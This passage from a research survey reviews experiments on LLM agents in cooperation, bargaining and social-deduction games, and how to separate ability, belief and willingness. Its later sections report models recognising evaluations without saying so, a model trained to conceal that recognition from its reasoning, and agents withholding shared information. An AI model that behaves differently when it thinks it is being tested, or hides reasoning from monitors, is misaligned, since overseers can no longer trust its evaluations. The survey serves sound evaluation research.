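The experiment covers a single decision and two models from one company. The useful context also repeated whether the arrangement was regional or local, so it may have worked by drawing attention to that fact. Greiche and colleagues did not have independent raters check that the formats meant the same thing. They also have no human data on how large the response should be, so an agent that goes from never transferring supplies to always transferring them could be overreacting.

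### Noise or information

These results support treating framing either as noise or as information about which norms apply. Testing many wordings and averaging the results suits the first case, but in the second it removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. For example, GPT-4's cooperation rates of 0% among executives and 99% among friends average to about 50%, which predicts its behaviour in neither setting.

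Whether a difference in results is noise or information depends on which part of the prompt changed. Differences caused by the format of a persona or the order of the options are noise in almost any study, while those caused by the relationship between two hospitals are information. Payoff scale is harder to classify. Multiplying abstract points by 1,000 should change nothing, but a criminal penalty 1,000 times as large is arguably a different situation. Researchers have to decide which changes ought to matter before seeing the results, because otherwise they can easily dismiss an unwelcome difference as noise.

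When wording adds noise to the results, the spread across wordings is as important as the average. Two GPT-5.2 agents that cooperate 98% of the time with one persona format and 23% with another average about 61%. But a company will deploy them with one particular prompt, so predicting their behaviour requires testing that prompt, along with small variations on it to see how fragile the result is.

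To learn how context affects a model's choices, researchers should keep the payoffs fixed and vary the relationship, role or rule that will differ in actual use. They should also hold the effects on outsiders constant, which GT-HarmBench's comparison between stories and bare payoffs doesn't do. A game with only payoffs is still useful as one condition, especially with neutral labels and shuffled options, but it is a poor baseline for what a model does "without framing".

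Rewriting the Prisoner's Dilemma as a story about neighbours sharing water may hide the textbook game but also bring in norms about neighbours. Using several unrelated stories helps to separate these two effects. It also helps to include a version of each story in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff, the same check that Bin Tareaf applied to last-round defections.

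## Separating ability, belief and willingness

A cooperation score doesn't distinguish between inability, false belief and unwillingness. If a colleague asks an AI agent for a sales figure and never receives it, the agent may have written an invalid message, wrongly believed that the colleague already had the figure, or understood everything and been unwilling to share it.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by using a separate test for each step that leads to a choice. An agent observes what has happened, forms a belief about what the others know, want or will do, and then picks an action.

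| Step | How it can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent misses or misreads an event | Ask it what happened, or give every agent the same record |
| Belief | It draws the wrong conclusion about another player | Ask for a prediction, or reveal the answer and see if play improves |
| Action | It chooses badly given what it believes | Work out the best action for that belief and compare |

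GPT-4's failure to alternate in Battle of the Sexes was a failure at the last step, since its predictions were correct.

Willingness has no comparable test. Researchers usually infer it after ruling out the other explanations, so if the failure happened at a step they didn't check, they can easily mistake it for unwillingness.

### Automating one side of an exchange

Another way to find the cause of a failure is to give one part of the interaction to a program that always does it correctly. If the group still fails, the cause must be in the parts the agents still control. This works only if the program leaves the rest of the agents' job unchanged.

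*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) applied this method to a simulated company in which ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own share of them. An agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks any number of times. Each task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but every agent's prompt includes an instruction to maximise the whole group's revenue.

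The sender gives up nothing by sending, and it keeps a copy. Sending therefore makes sense for an agent that puts any weight above zero on its partner's points, whereas cooperating in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma made sense only if that weight was large enough. Yadav and colleagues made helping easy because they expect more failures when the helper has to give something up.

To find the highest possible score, the researchers wrote a program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it can. A task takes two rounds, one to collect the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 in 20 rounds. The program averaged 204 because copies of the pieces spread among the agents and later tasks needed fewer requests.

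The researchers then tested eight models, with five runs in each condition. In one condition, a program made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer them. In another, a program answered every request truthfully and the agents decided what to ask for. In both conditions, the agents submitted their own tasks. The table shows the tasks completed as a share of the 204.

| Model | Baseline | Replies automated | Requests automated |
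|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 25.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |

When a program replied to its requests, o3 scored near the ceiling, so it can clearly ask for what it needs and submit the results. When a program made the requests and o3 had to reply, o3 did no better than at baseline. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withhold information. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite problem, since it did well when a program made the requests and badly when it had to make them itself.

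The paper's title refers to cases such as o3, which did worse than the less capable o3-mini. Across all eight models, the correlation between general ability and tasks completed was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative.

### Did automation isolate willingness?

When a program took over the requests and made them perfectly, o3-mini fell from 50.4% of the ceiling to 17.2%. The group should have finished at least as many tasks as before if the agents had kept answering and submitting as they did, so the automation must have changed how o3-mini did the rest of its job.

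o3-mini answered 76.5% of requests, down from 94.6%. The effect on whole tasks can be larger, because a task needs all of its pieces. If an agent lacks all four pieces and each request succeeds independently, the chance of getting them all at the first attempt falls from 80% (0.946 to the power of 4) to 34%.

But o3-mini also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, compared with 95.4% at baseline. Unwillingness to share can't explain this, because submitting a finished task earns money for both the agent and the group. This is even clearer with GPT-5-mini. When requests were automated, it answered a larger share of them (65.0% instead of 45.4%), yet it finished about half as many tasks, and the share of ready tasks it submitted fell from 95.1% to 70.5%.

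A heavier workload could explain both changes. Multiplying messages per task by tasks completed gives roughly 450 messages in a baseline run of o3-mini and 820 in a run with automated requests. The program asked for every missing piece in every round, so it repeated unanswered requests. Each reply had to give the exact name and value of every piece in a strict data format. An agent with a long list of requests might overlook some of them, and neglect its own tasks, without deliberately withholding anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost reached the ceiling under the same conditions, so the workload was manageable for that model, but it may be more capable than o3-mini.

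Automating the replies, by contrast, reduced the agents' workload because they no longer had to answer anyone. Scores above 90% in that condition show that a model can request and submit when it has nothing else to do.

The response rates are also uncertain. In a separate comparison of game lengths, Yadav and colleagues give o3-mini's baseline response rate over 20 rounds as 70.5%, not 94.6%, although the number of completed tasks is identical. If the lower figure is right, automating the requests didn't make o3-mini less responsive.

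The researchers also searched the agents' private reasoning for words about withholding, leverage and putting their own tasks first. Such language appeared in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's. The o3-mini agents almost never wrote about withholding even though they performed badly, averaging only 27 tasks per run in this analysis.

This leaves o3 as the best case for deliberate withholding, but it may have misunderstood the rules. In one entry it planned to "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." The published prompt instructs agents to "transfer" information without mentioning that the sender keeps a copy. If o3 thought it would lose whatever it sent, keeping a piece it needed for its own task was reasonable even if it was trying to help the group. It could have learned that senders keep a copy by checking its own list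 after sending something, but no one tested whether it had.

A better test would tell the agents in the prompt that senders keep their copies. It would also have a program submit finished tasks too, so that the agents only had to reply, and keep the number of requests close to the baseline level. If an agent still didn't reply, inability or a mistaken belief would be much harder to blame.

### Instructions, bonuses and hidden progress

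Yadav and colleagues also tried three ways to improve the baseline. The first explicitly told agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit as soon as possible. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid the other agents' progress. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

| Model | Baseline | Instructions | Bonus | Hidden progress |
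|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which fits the view that o3 needed a reason to share. But an agent that is paid to share can also infer that sharing isn't a loss, so the bonus could have corrected a false belief. The percentage of ready tasks that o3 submitted also rose, from 44.6% to 77.4%, though the bonus didn't reward submitting.

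GPT-5-mini and o3-mini improved more with instructions than with the bonus. That is a little surprising if they were mainly unwilling to share, although the instructions included an order to send information.

Hiding progress removed the table of each agent's revenue, the public system messages and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. Any improvement could therefore come from less rivalry, a shorter prompt or the loss of old plans. Claude Sonnet 4's decline is small compared with the variation between its runs and may be due to chance.

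### Beliefs that don't reach the action

The withholding study had to judge the agents' beliefs from what they wrote, but *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for beliefs inside the models. It tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-choice games, a simplified form of poker, and a word game in which one player secretly doesn't know the word. In one version of the repeated game, the opponent chose action A with a fixed probability, which the agent had to infer from past rounds.

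As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers. Sobotka and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate a hidden fact about the game, such as the opponent's probability of choosing A. They also asked the model for its own estimate in words. The probe was more accurate than the model's stated estimate in four of five tasks, so a model can contain better information than it reports. They call what the probe recovers an internal belief, without assuming that the model uses it.

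Another version tests how beliefs change. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and a second type plays it 63% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, a model should multiply the odds that it is the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. One play of A should therefore raise the probability of the second type from 50% to 69%. The models' internal beliefs followed this rule fairly well in early rounds. By round 10, the correlation between their updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial level, and the models reacted too weakly to new evidence.

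To test how well the model acted on its beliefs, the researchers calculated which action would earn the most if the probe's estimate were right. That action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games, but this figure counts even tiny gains. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random choice and the best possible play, which is a better measure because it reflects the size of the gains. Acting on the probe's estimate would have covered almost all of the rest.

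Part of this gap doesn't involve beliefs about the opponent. The payoffs were random numbers, and in half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does, so the agent only has to compare the payoffs correctly. The models also favoured the letter A, even when B came first. They often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B.

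The probe may contribute to the estimates in this test, because a similar formula using only the visible history estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well. However, the models also failed to act on the estimates they stated in words, so the gap between estimates and actions doesn't depend on the probe.

Sobotka and colleagues then changed the internal numbers to push a model towards a different belief about its opponent. In the repeated games, its choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the belief into the prompt affected choices more strongly but didn't reliably raise payoffs.

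Good play doesn't prove that an agent has the right belief either. Llama chose the best action 94% of the time in the version where the opponent's type was hardest to read from Llama's internal activations. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type.

These are old models, and they had to answer with a single letter, without writing out their reasoning. The newer GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap between belief and action in games with two actions, but the gap returned in games with three.

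### Knowing what the other side wants

In bargaining, an obvious way for an agent to use a correct belief is to trade what matters little to it for what matters a lot. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. They had to agree on ten terms, including price, colour, delivery date and warranty, and each side had its own private weights for them. In some conditions, one or both sides saw a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations. The table shows average scores over completed deals, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

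| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller raised the *buyer's* score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. These averages leave out failed negotiations, which makes the effect on the buyer look better than it was. If failures count as 0, the buyer's score hardly changes (0.57 without the information and 0.56 with it), and the seller's drops from 0.39 to 0.31.

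The agents had noticed the information. Another language model read their reasoning and extracted their beliefs about the other side. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed agents' beliefs correctly named one of the other side's top five priorities and the direction it wanted. But when these agents moved an offer towards what the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return.

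The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much each side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. With this requirement, when both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the completed deals were no more efficient.

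The researchers conclude that the agents understand their partners but lack the strategy to use what they know. The sellers may also have conceded willingly, since a model trained to be helpful may treat a list of the buyer's priorities as a list of requests. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the seller a short list of complete deals and asking which is best for it and which the buyer would accept. If it answered correctly but still gave the value away in negotiation, the cause would more likely be unwillingness to hold out, or the lack of a plan that lasts several turns, than an inability to compare deals.

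The gap isn't a fixed limit of language models. In TERMS-Bench, described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7's shortfall disappeared once it learned its opponent's type, though the opponent was scripted and the bargaining rules were simpler.

### Getting lost and misjudging others

Agents that have to move around can fail before any social reasoning begins. In *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), based on the video game *Among Us*, crewmates walk through rooms to complete tasks while hidden impostors try to eliminate them. The players periodically vote on whom to eject. A crewmate that votes for the wrong player may have reasoned badly, or it may have missed the impostor's attack because it was stuck behind a door.

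The open models in the study had serious trouble navigating. In games without impostors, the best of them, GPT-OSS-120B, completed only half of its tasks. Shindo and colleagues therefore added a route planner that suggests each agent's next move, and with it GPT-OSS-120B completed all of its tasks. In games with the planner, five crewmates and two impostors, the impostors won about 93% of the time. Only 29.9% of the crewmates' votes went to an impostor, compared with 33% for random voting. The researchers conclude that the models' social reasoning remains weak even with the planner handling navigation.

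The voting figures don't settle this. An analysis of 64,184 votes from the same set of games reports accuracy as 40.2% in one place and 43.1% in another. Accuracy is also hard to compare with chance, which is 33% only while all seven players remain and a crewmate is choosing among six others, two of them impostors. Chance rises to 40% after one crewmate is gone and 50% after two. Without knowing how many players remained at each vote, no one can tell whether the models did better or worse than random voting.

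Even a score at chance could result from a failure at the first step, observation. Agents could see only four tiles in each direction, and just 12.5% of votes cited concrete evidence, such as seeing a kill. Those votes were right 48.2% of the time. Many of the other votes may have come from agents that had seen nothing useful.

Besides helping crewmates navigate, the planner gave impostors routes to any crewmates they could see, and the impostors' advantage grew when it was on. Like the automated requests in the company simulation, it solved one problem but also changed the rest of the game.

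Shindo and colleagues also argue that navigation doesn't explain the poor voting. When they increased the number of rooms from 4 to 16, the share of tasks completed fell from 46% to 30%, while voting accuracy stayed near 33%. But accuracy was already close to chance and had little room to fall, so this doesn't show that navigation and judgement are independent. A more direct test would remove movement from the task by giving every model the same written record of a game, with enough evidence to identify the impostor, and asking for a vote. A model that still guessed at random would be failing to reason from the evidence.

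## Errors that a simplified environment introduces

All of these tests depend on the environment containing the problem its designer intended. When it doesn't, researchers can attribute behaviour to an agent when it came from the test's rules, scoring or appearance.

### A shared stock that couldn't run out

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) describe a mistake of this kind in their own experiment. Groups of four agents drew materials from a shared stock for eight periods. The stock began at 200 units and partly refilled after each period, and an agent could request up to 36 units at a time. In one condition, each agent also had a reserve that started at 50 units. Its requests added to the reserve, and the program subtracted 20 units every period. The program permanently removed any agent whose reserve reached zero.

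The code granted every request in full, even when the stock was too low to cover it, and an empty stock always refilled to 30 units. Because the stock could never collapse, the environment lacked the dilemma its description suggests, in which each agent gains by taking more but everyone suffers if they all do. The table shows the reserve an agent would have after eight periods, calculated from the published rules.

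| | Others request 15 | Others request 36 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent requests 15** | 10 | 10 |
| **Agent requests 36** | 178 | 178 |

In this environment, four greedy agents end up with 178 each, while four restrained ones end up with 10 each, and no agent's choice affects the others. In a real dilemma, the four greedy agents would end up worse off than the four restrained ones.

After the game, Downes and colleagues asked the surviving agents how much they would request for each amount the others might request. None answered like a free rider, who takes the maximum whatever the others do. About 30% of people were free riders in a similar exercise based on a different game. A researcher who trusted the prompt might have concluded that the models were unusually cooperative. The groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended every game with a stock of about 30 units, but this does not show that they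 coordinated, because simple scripts that always requested 36 ended with about the same stock.

Between 22% and 32% of the agents with a reserve ran out, depending on the model, because they requested too little. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the story about a shared resource and ignored the rule that governed their survival. An arithmetic error is at least as plausible for Claude. Its failed agents requested an average of 13.4 units a period when they needed 13.75. They could have requested enough without depleting the shared stock, since four scripts that each requested 13.75 left 75 units in it at the end.

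Researchers can check whether an environment lacks a dilemma before they run any model, by simulating the payoffs with scripts as in the table. If there is a dilemma, a greedy agent among restrained ones should do better than its neighbours, and a group of greedy agents should do worse than a group of restrained ones. The Schelling diagrams in *SocialJax* serve the same purpose. Downes and colleagues would fix their environment by limiting requests to the available stock and letting an empty stock stay empty.

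### Whether a number in a prompt is a stake

Downes and colleagues designed the experiment to address a different problem. They argue that a model trained to predict text has no interests of its own, so a payoff in a prompt gives it nothing to lose. In their view, a number becomes a stake only if it persists and limits what the agent can do later. They therefore compared agents that had a reserve with agents that only read about payoffs that had no consequences.

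The reserve did change behaviour. In the last period, Claude agents without a reserve requested 17.7 units more than their mid-game average, compared with 6.0 more for those with one. When asked what they would request if the others took little, Llama 4 Maverick agents without a reserve said 30 units or more, and those with one said about 18. The answers from Amazon's Nova Pro shifted in the same direction, but Claude's didn't change.

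However, the reserve also gave agents a running balance and an arithmetic problem to solve. An agent with no interests could work out that it needed an average of at least 13.75 units a period and answer 18 to leave a margin. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a control version that displays the same balance but never removes anyone, which would separate these explanations.

In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) instead blame the environments, which they argue often leave out or barely specify the rules, incentives and flows of information that shape behaviour in real societies. If they are right, better environments should produce more realistic behaviour, whereas Downes and colleagues' view implies that agents without interests will behave unrealistically even in a well-built environment. The experiment can't show which view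 is right, because its environment was inadequate on both.

"Binding" can also mean several things. A consequence may carry forward and restrict later choices, as the reserve did. An agent may pursue an objective that depends on its balance. Or outcomes may change the agent itself, as they did when Leibo and colleagues trained agents by trial and error. Downes and colleagues think text-trained models lack the third kind, but they tested only the first. One objection is that people free-ride in laboratories over trivial sums. Downes and colleagues reply that people bring with them a lifetime of competition and concern for reputation.

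This dispute matters more for simulating people than for predicting AI agents. An agent that manages a purchasing budget also reads its balance as a number in a prompt and can't buy anything once the money is gone. A test that enforces its limits resembles that job more closely than a test that only describes them, whether or not the model has interests.

### A welfare gain that came from the offer form

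Even when the environment contains the right problem, the score may measure something else. Zhu and Chang (2026) found this problem in their own simulation of hotel bookings, described in *When Guardrails Look Effective*. One copy of a model played the hotel and another played the guest. Each of the 30 invented guests placed private values on features such as breakfast, a view and late checkout.

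Zhu and Chang tested whether two marketplace rules would improve the trades. One stopped the hotel from asking about a guest's budget or urgency, and the other from forcing optional extras into the basic package. They scored each booking by its *welfare*, which is the package's value to the guest, minus its cost to the hotel and the value of the guest's best alternative. The price cancels out, as it did in the earlier sale, where the two gains always added up to 40. The rules can therefore raise welfare only by increasing the number of worthwhile bookings or improving the packages.

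| Model | Welfare gain from both rules, original | Welfare gain, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +28.8 | +23.8 |

In the original version, hotels under the rules filled in a form that listed a basic package and optional extras, and a program chose the best combination for the guest. Hotels without the rules could offer only a single package, which the guest had to accept or reject. The comparison therefore mixed the effect of the rules with the effect of a better form. In the corrected version, every hotel used the same form and every guest used the same program, and only the 3B result clearly differed from zero. It was negative.

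Each of these bookings also ran only once per condition. Zhu and Chang ran the four guests with the largest gains in the corrected 14B results three more times under each condition, and their average gain fell from +229 to +37.6. Some of that fall was expected, because the most extreme results usually shrink when repeated. But one gain became a loss and another disappeared, even though the researchers had set the models' randomness low.

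It is also unclear whether the hotels were trying to make money. Hotels with the standard "self-interested" prompt earned an average profit of 57.5, while those with a prompt that pressed them harder for profit earned 33.8. Six bookings per prompt are too few to show that the added pressure lowered profit, but the result does mean researchers can't assume a model will maximise profit just because a prompt calls it self-interested.

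To check the scoring, Zhu and Chang replaced the model with two scripted hotels. The first maximised profit by offering the most valuable package and charging the guest everything it was worth. For this hotel, the two rules raised the guests' gain by 44.0 and cut the hotel's profit by 68.5, so welfare fell by 24.5. The second hotel forced guests to buy extras that cost more to provide than they were worth. The rules again raised the guests' gain by 44.0 but cut the hotel's profit by only 25.3, so welfare rose by 18.7. A researcher who recorded only the guests' gains would have judged the rules equally successful in both cases.

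The scripts show that the score can detect a real improvement, and that whether the rules help depends on how the hotel behaves. Zhu and Chang call the original result invalid and the corrected one inconclusive, which seems right. They have not shown that such rules fail, and results from their small, old models are weak evidence about the agents companies use now.

Other tests can use even simpler scripts, such as agents that always accept, always repeat the same move, or choose at random. If one of these scores as well as a language model, a high score is no evidence of social reasoning. Researchers also need a script that plays well, because a test is useless if good play scores no better than random play, even when no trivial agent scores well.

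### When the prompt gives away the result

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 simulations of collective human behaviour and proposed six principles, whose initials form the name. Agents should have different *profiles*, *interact* with one another rather than react to the researcher's summaries, and keep a lasting *memory*. Prompts should use *minimal control* by not telling agents how to behave. Agents should be *unaware* of the hypothesis. For *realism*, researchers should compare the results with human data and not only with an idealised theory. Of the 34 simulations they could assess, 31 broke at least one principle.

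Some of these principles don't apply when the goal is to predict how AI agents will behave. Identical profiles are realistic if a company runs many copies of one model, and agreement with human data doesn't matter. Minimal control and unawareness matter for both purposes. Zhou and colleagues gave five models the prompts from the 34 simulations and asked what each simulation was studying. The models were right 47.6% of the time. The researchers then repeated five of the experiments with changed designs.

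| Experiment | Original design | Changed design |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias; 56% end up believing | Instruction removed; 33% end up believing |
| Friends and enemies | Agents see everyone's relationships; 61% of groups are "balanced" | Agents infer relationships from conversation; 34% are balanced |
| Passing on a message | Prompt asks for accuracy | Instruction removed; message changes faster |
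| Following the crowd | Agents read how many others chose each answer | Agents hear others' views in a discussion; they switch answers less |
| Growth of a social network | Agents see how many friends each person has | Agents talk first; the network looks more like real ones |

The fake-news result is the clearest. Much of the bias came from an instruction to be biased, so the original experiment partly measured obedience to that instruction. The message experiment is weaker evidence of a flaw, because repeating a message accurately is a different task from just passing it on.

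The second experiment tests a theory from social psychology, which counts a group of three as balanced if, for example, all are friends or two friends share an enemy. Agents produced fewer balanced groups under the changed design. When Zhou and colleagues tested their changes separately, hiding the experiment's purpose had the largest effect. Some agents in the original design had cited the theory by name in their reasoning. Making agents infer relationships had almost no effect by itself. This is evidence against the explanation that the changed design made the task harder and agents misjudged who liked whom.

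### How well models recognise a test

Guessing the hypothesis is one form of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In an early measurement, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

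Newer models seem to be better at this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 scores, because the transcripts and questions differed. Li and colleagues found that a badly chosen set of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the difference between many of the models.

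Models may also identify tests by their format rather than their purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 37 open models could tell tests from real requests. The best model scored 0.714 on chat transcripts. On prompts where some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked casual, the best score was 0.622, and one Gemma model fell from 0.676 to 0.508. This is a problem for restricted environments, because a payoff table with two lettered options looks like a test whatever its purpose.

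A more realistic environment can make a test harder for models to recognise, but doesn't always hide it. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated version of the coding tool Claude Code. When it reproduced ordinary tasks from the institute's own work, the best model they tested could tell the simulation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still recognised the tests.

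Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task itself may not make a prediction less accurate, because the same task would cause the same suspicion in real use. This argument holds for a hard negotiation, which an agent may well meet at work, but not for a bare Prisoner's Dilemma, which an agent will almost never meet outside a test.

### Why stated awareness can be low

Cobben and colleagues checked their story-based games for evaluation awareness and found signs of it in 0.34% of samples on average, with no model above 2%. This suggests the models rarely wrote about being tested, but they could have recognised a test without mentioning it.

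*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives two reasons to treat such counts as a lower bound: a model may not state what it has recognised, and researchers often see only part of its reasoning. Seeing only part can make a large relative difference. In *Value Leakage* (2026), 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning records showed clear awareness, compared with 2.6% of the summarised ones.

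The best evidence that models can recognise a test without saying so comes from the AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026).

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

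Anyone who counted only spontaneous mentions of being tested would wrongly conclude that awareness had fallen. Asking the model directly can overstate awareness, because the question may suggest a possibility that the model had not considered while it was acting.

Researchers can also look for signs of test awareness inside the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes like those described earlier on six open models. The probes separated test prompts from real ones with scores above 0.7, although at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. On individual prompts, the probe's reading was almost unrelated to what the model wrote. Models may recognise tests without saying so, or the probes may detect features of the prompts that the models never interpret as signs of a test.

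Donnelly and colleagues tested methods for detecting whether a model recognises a test. They trained a model to print a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised one, and to leave any mention of being tested out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, using three families of methods that had no information about what the symbol meant. None predicted it reliably, so there is currently no dependable way to tell whether an agent thought it was in a test during a particular game.

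### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some researchers vary how much a prompt looks like a test and measure how models' answers change. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote 371 role-playing prompts to look more like real use. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13.

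This looks like a large effect of evaluation awareness, but rewriting the prompts could also change the task. In the published example, the original prompt asks the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a rival. In the rewritten version, a user competing for a promotion asks for help damaging a real colleague's reputation. A model could reasonably play the character but refuse the user without recognising either prompt as a test.

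Nayan and colleagues kept each harmful request the same and changed only the context around it. On average, 35 open models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered the rate to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If models simply behaved better in tests, these two changes should have had opposite effects. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

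Changing the model directly also gives mixed results. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem altered the internal activity associated with test awareness and found significant changes in safety behaviour that differed between models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment in which explicit reasoning about being in a test reduced covert misbehaviour, and removing that reasoning increased it. Donnelly and colleagues cite another study that found at most small effects in open models. Researchers therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

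Researchers can vary how much a bargaining or cooperation game looks like a test while keeping the payoffs, the task and the effects on outsiders the same. They can also ask agents to restate the rules, explain how each player's choices affect the others, and guess what the experiment is about. Asking separate copies of the agent, or waiting until after the last move, prevents these questions from influencing play.

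The answers can reveal several errors at once. An agent that describes a rule missing from the code has probably been misled by the prompt, as the agents with the inexhaustible stock may have been. An agent that names the Prisoner's Dilemma, or says the researcher wants to see cooperation, may have played the way it thought it was expected to. A correct guess doesn't prove the agent was thinking this during the game. But, as Li and colleagues argue, a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

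## When a result carries over to another setting

Even without these errors, an experiment's results may hold only in the environment where it was run. Economists have argued since the 2000s about when results from small games with human players hold in other settings, and much of that argument applies to AI agents.

### Money, morals and scrutiny

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, treat a choice as a trade-off between money and conscience. A person who takes action a gets

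U(a, v, n, s) = W(a, v) + M(a, v, n, s)

Here W is the value of the money the action brings, and M is its moral payoff, which is negative if the action feels wrong. The stakes, v, affect both. M also depends on n, the strength of the social norm against the action, and on s, how closely other people scrutinise it.

Suppose a seller can gain $5 by passing off a damaged item as a good one. The seller would give up $7 to avoid feeling dishonest when someone is watching, but only $2 when nobody is, and so cheats only when unobserved. An experimenter who saw only the observed sale would record the seller as honest, although the seller's preferences are the same in both situations.

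Higher stakes increase the gain from cheating, but they also strengthen the moral reason not to cheat, because the victim loses more. Levitt and List expect the financial motive to be stronger in most cases, but the evidence they cite is mixed. In one dictator game, raising the pot from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of the money. In another experiment, giving did not differ perceptibly between $10 and $40.

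They discuss six ways a laboratory can differ from the setting a researcher wants to predict. Each has a rough counterpart for AI agents.

| Concern | People in a laboratory | AI agents in a restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny | They know that a researcher is studying them | The model may recognise a test |
| Lack of anonymity | The researcher can link each choice to a person | The model may expect someone to read its output |
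| Context | They bring norms and experience that the researcher can't control | Training brings associations with familiar games |
| Stakes | The sums are usually small | The payoffs are usually numbers in a prompt |
| Selection | Volunteers may differ from people who do the real task | The models and prompts in the test may differ from those in use |
| Artificial limits on choices and time | They have a few options and an hour or two | They have a few options and a few rounds |

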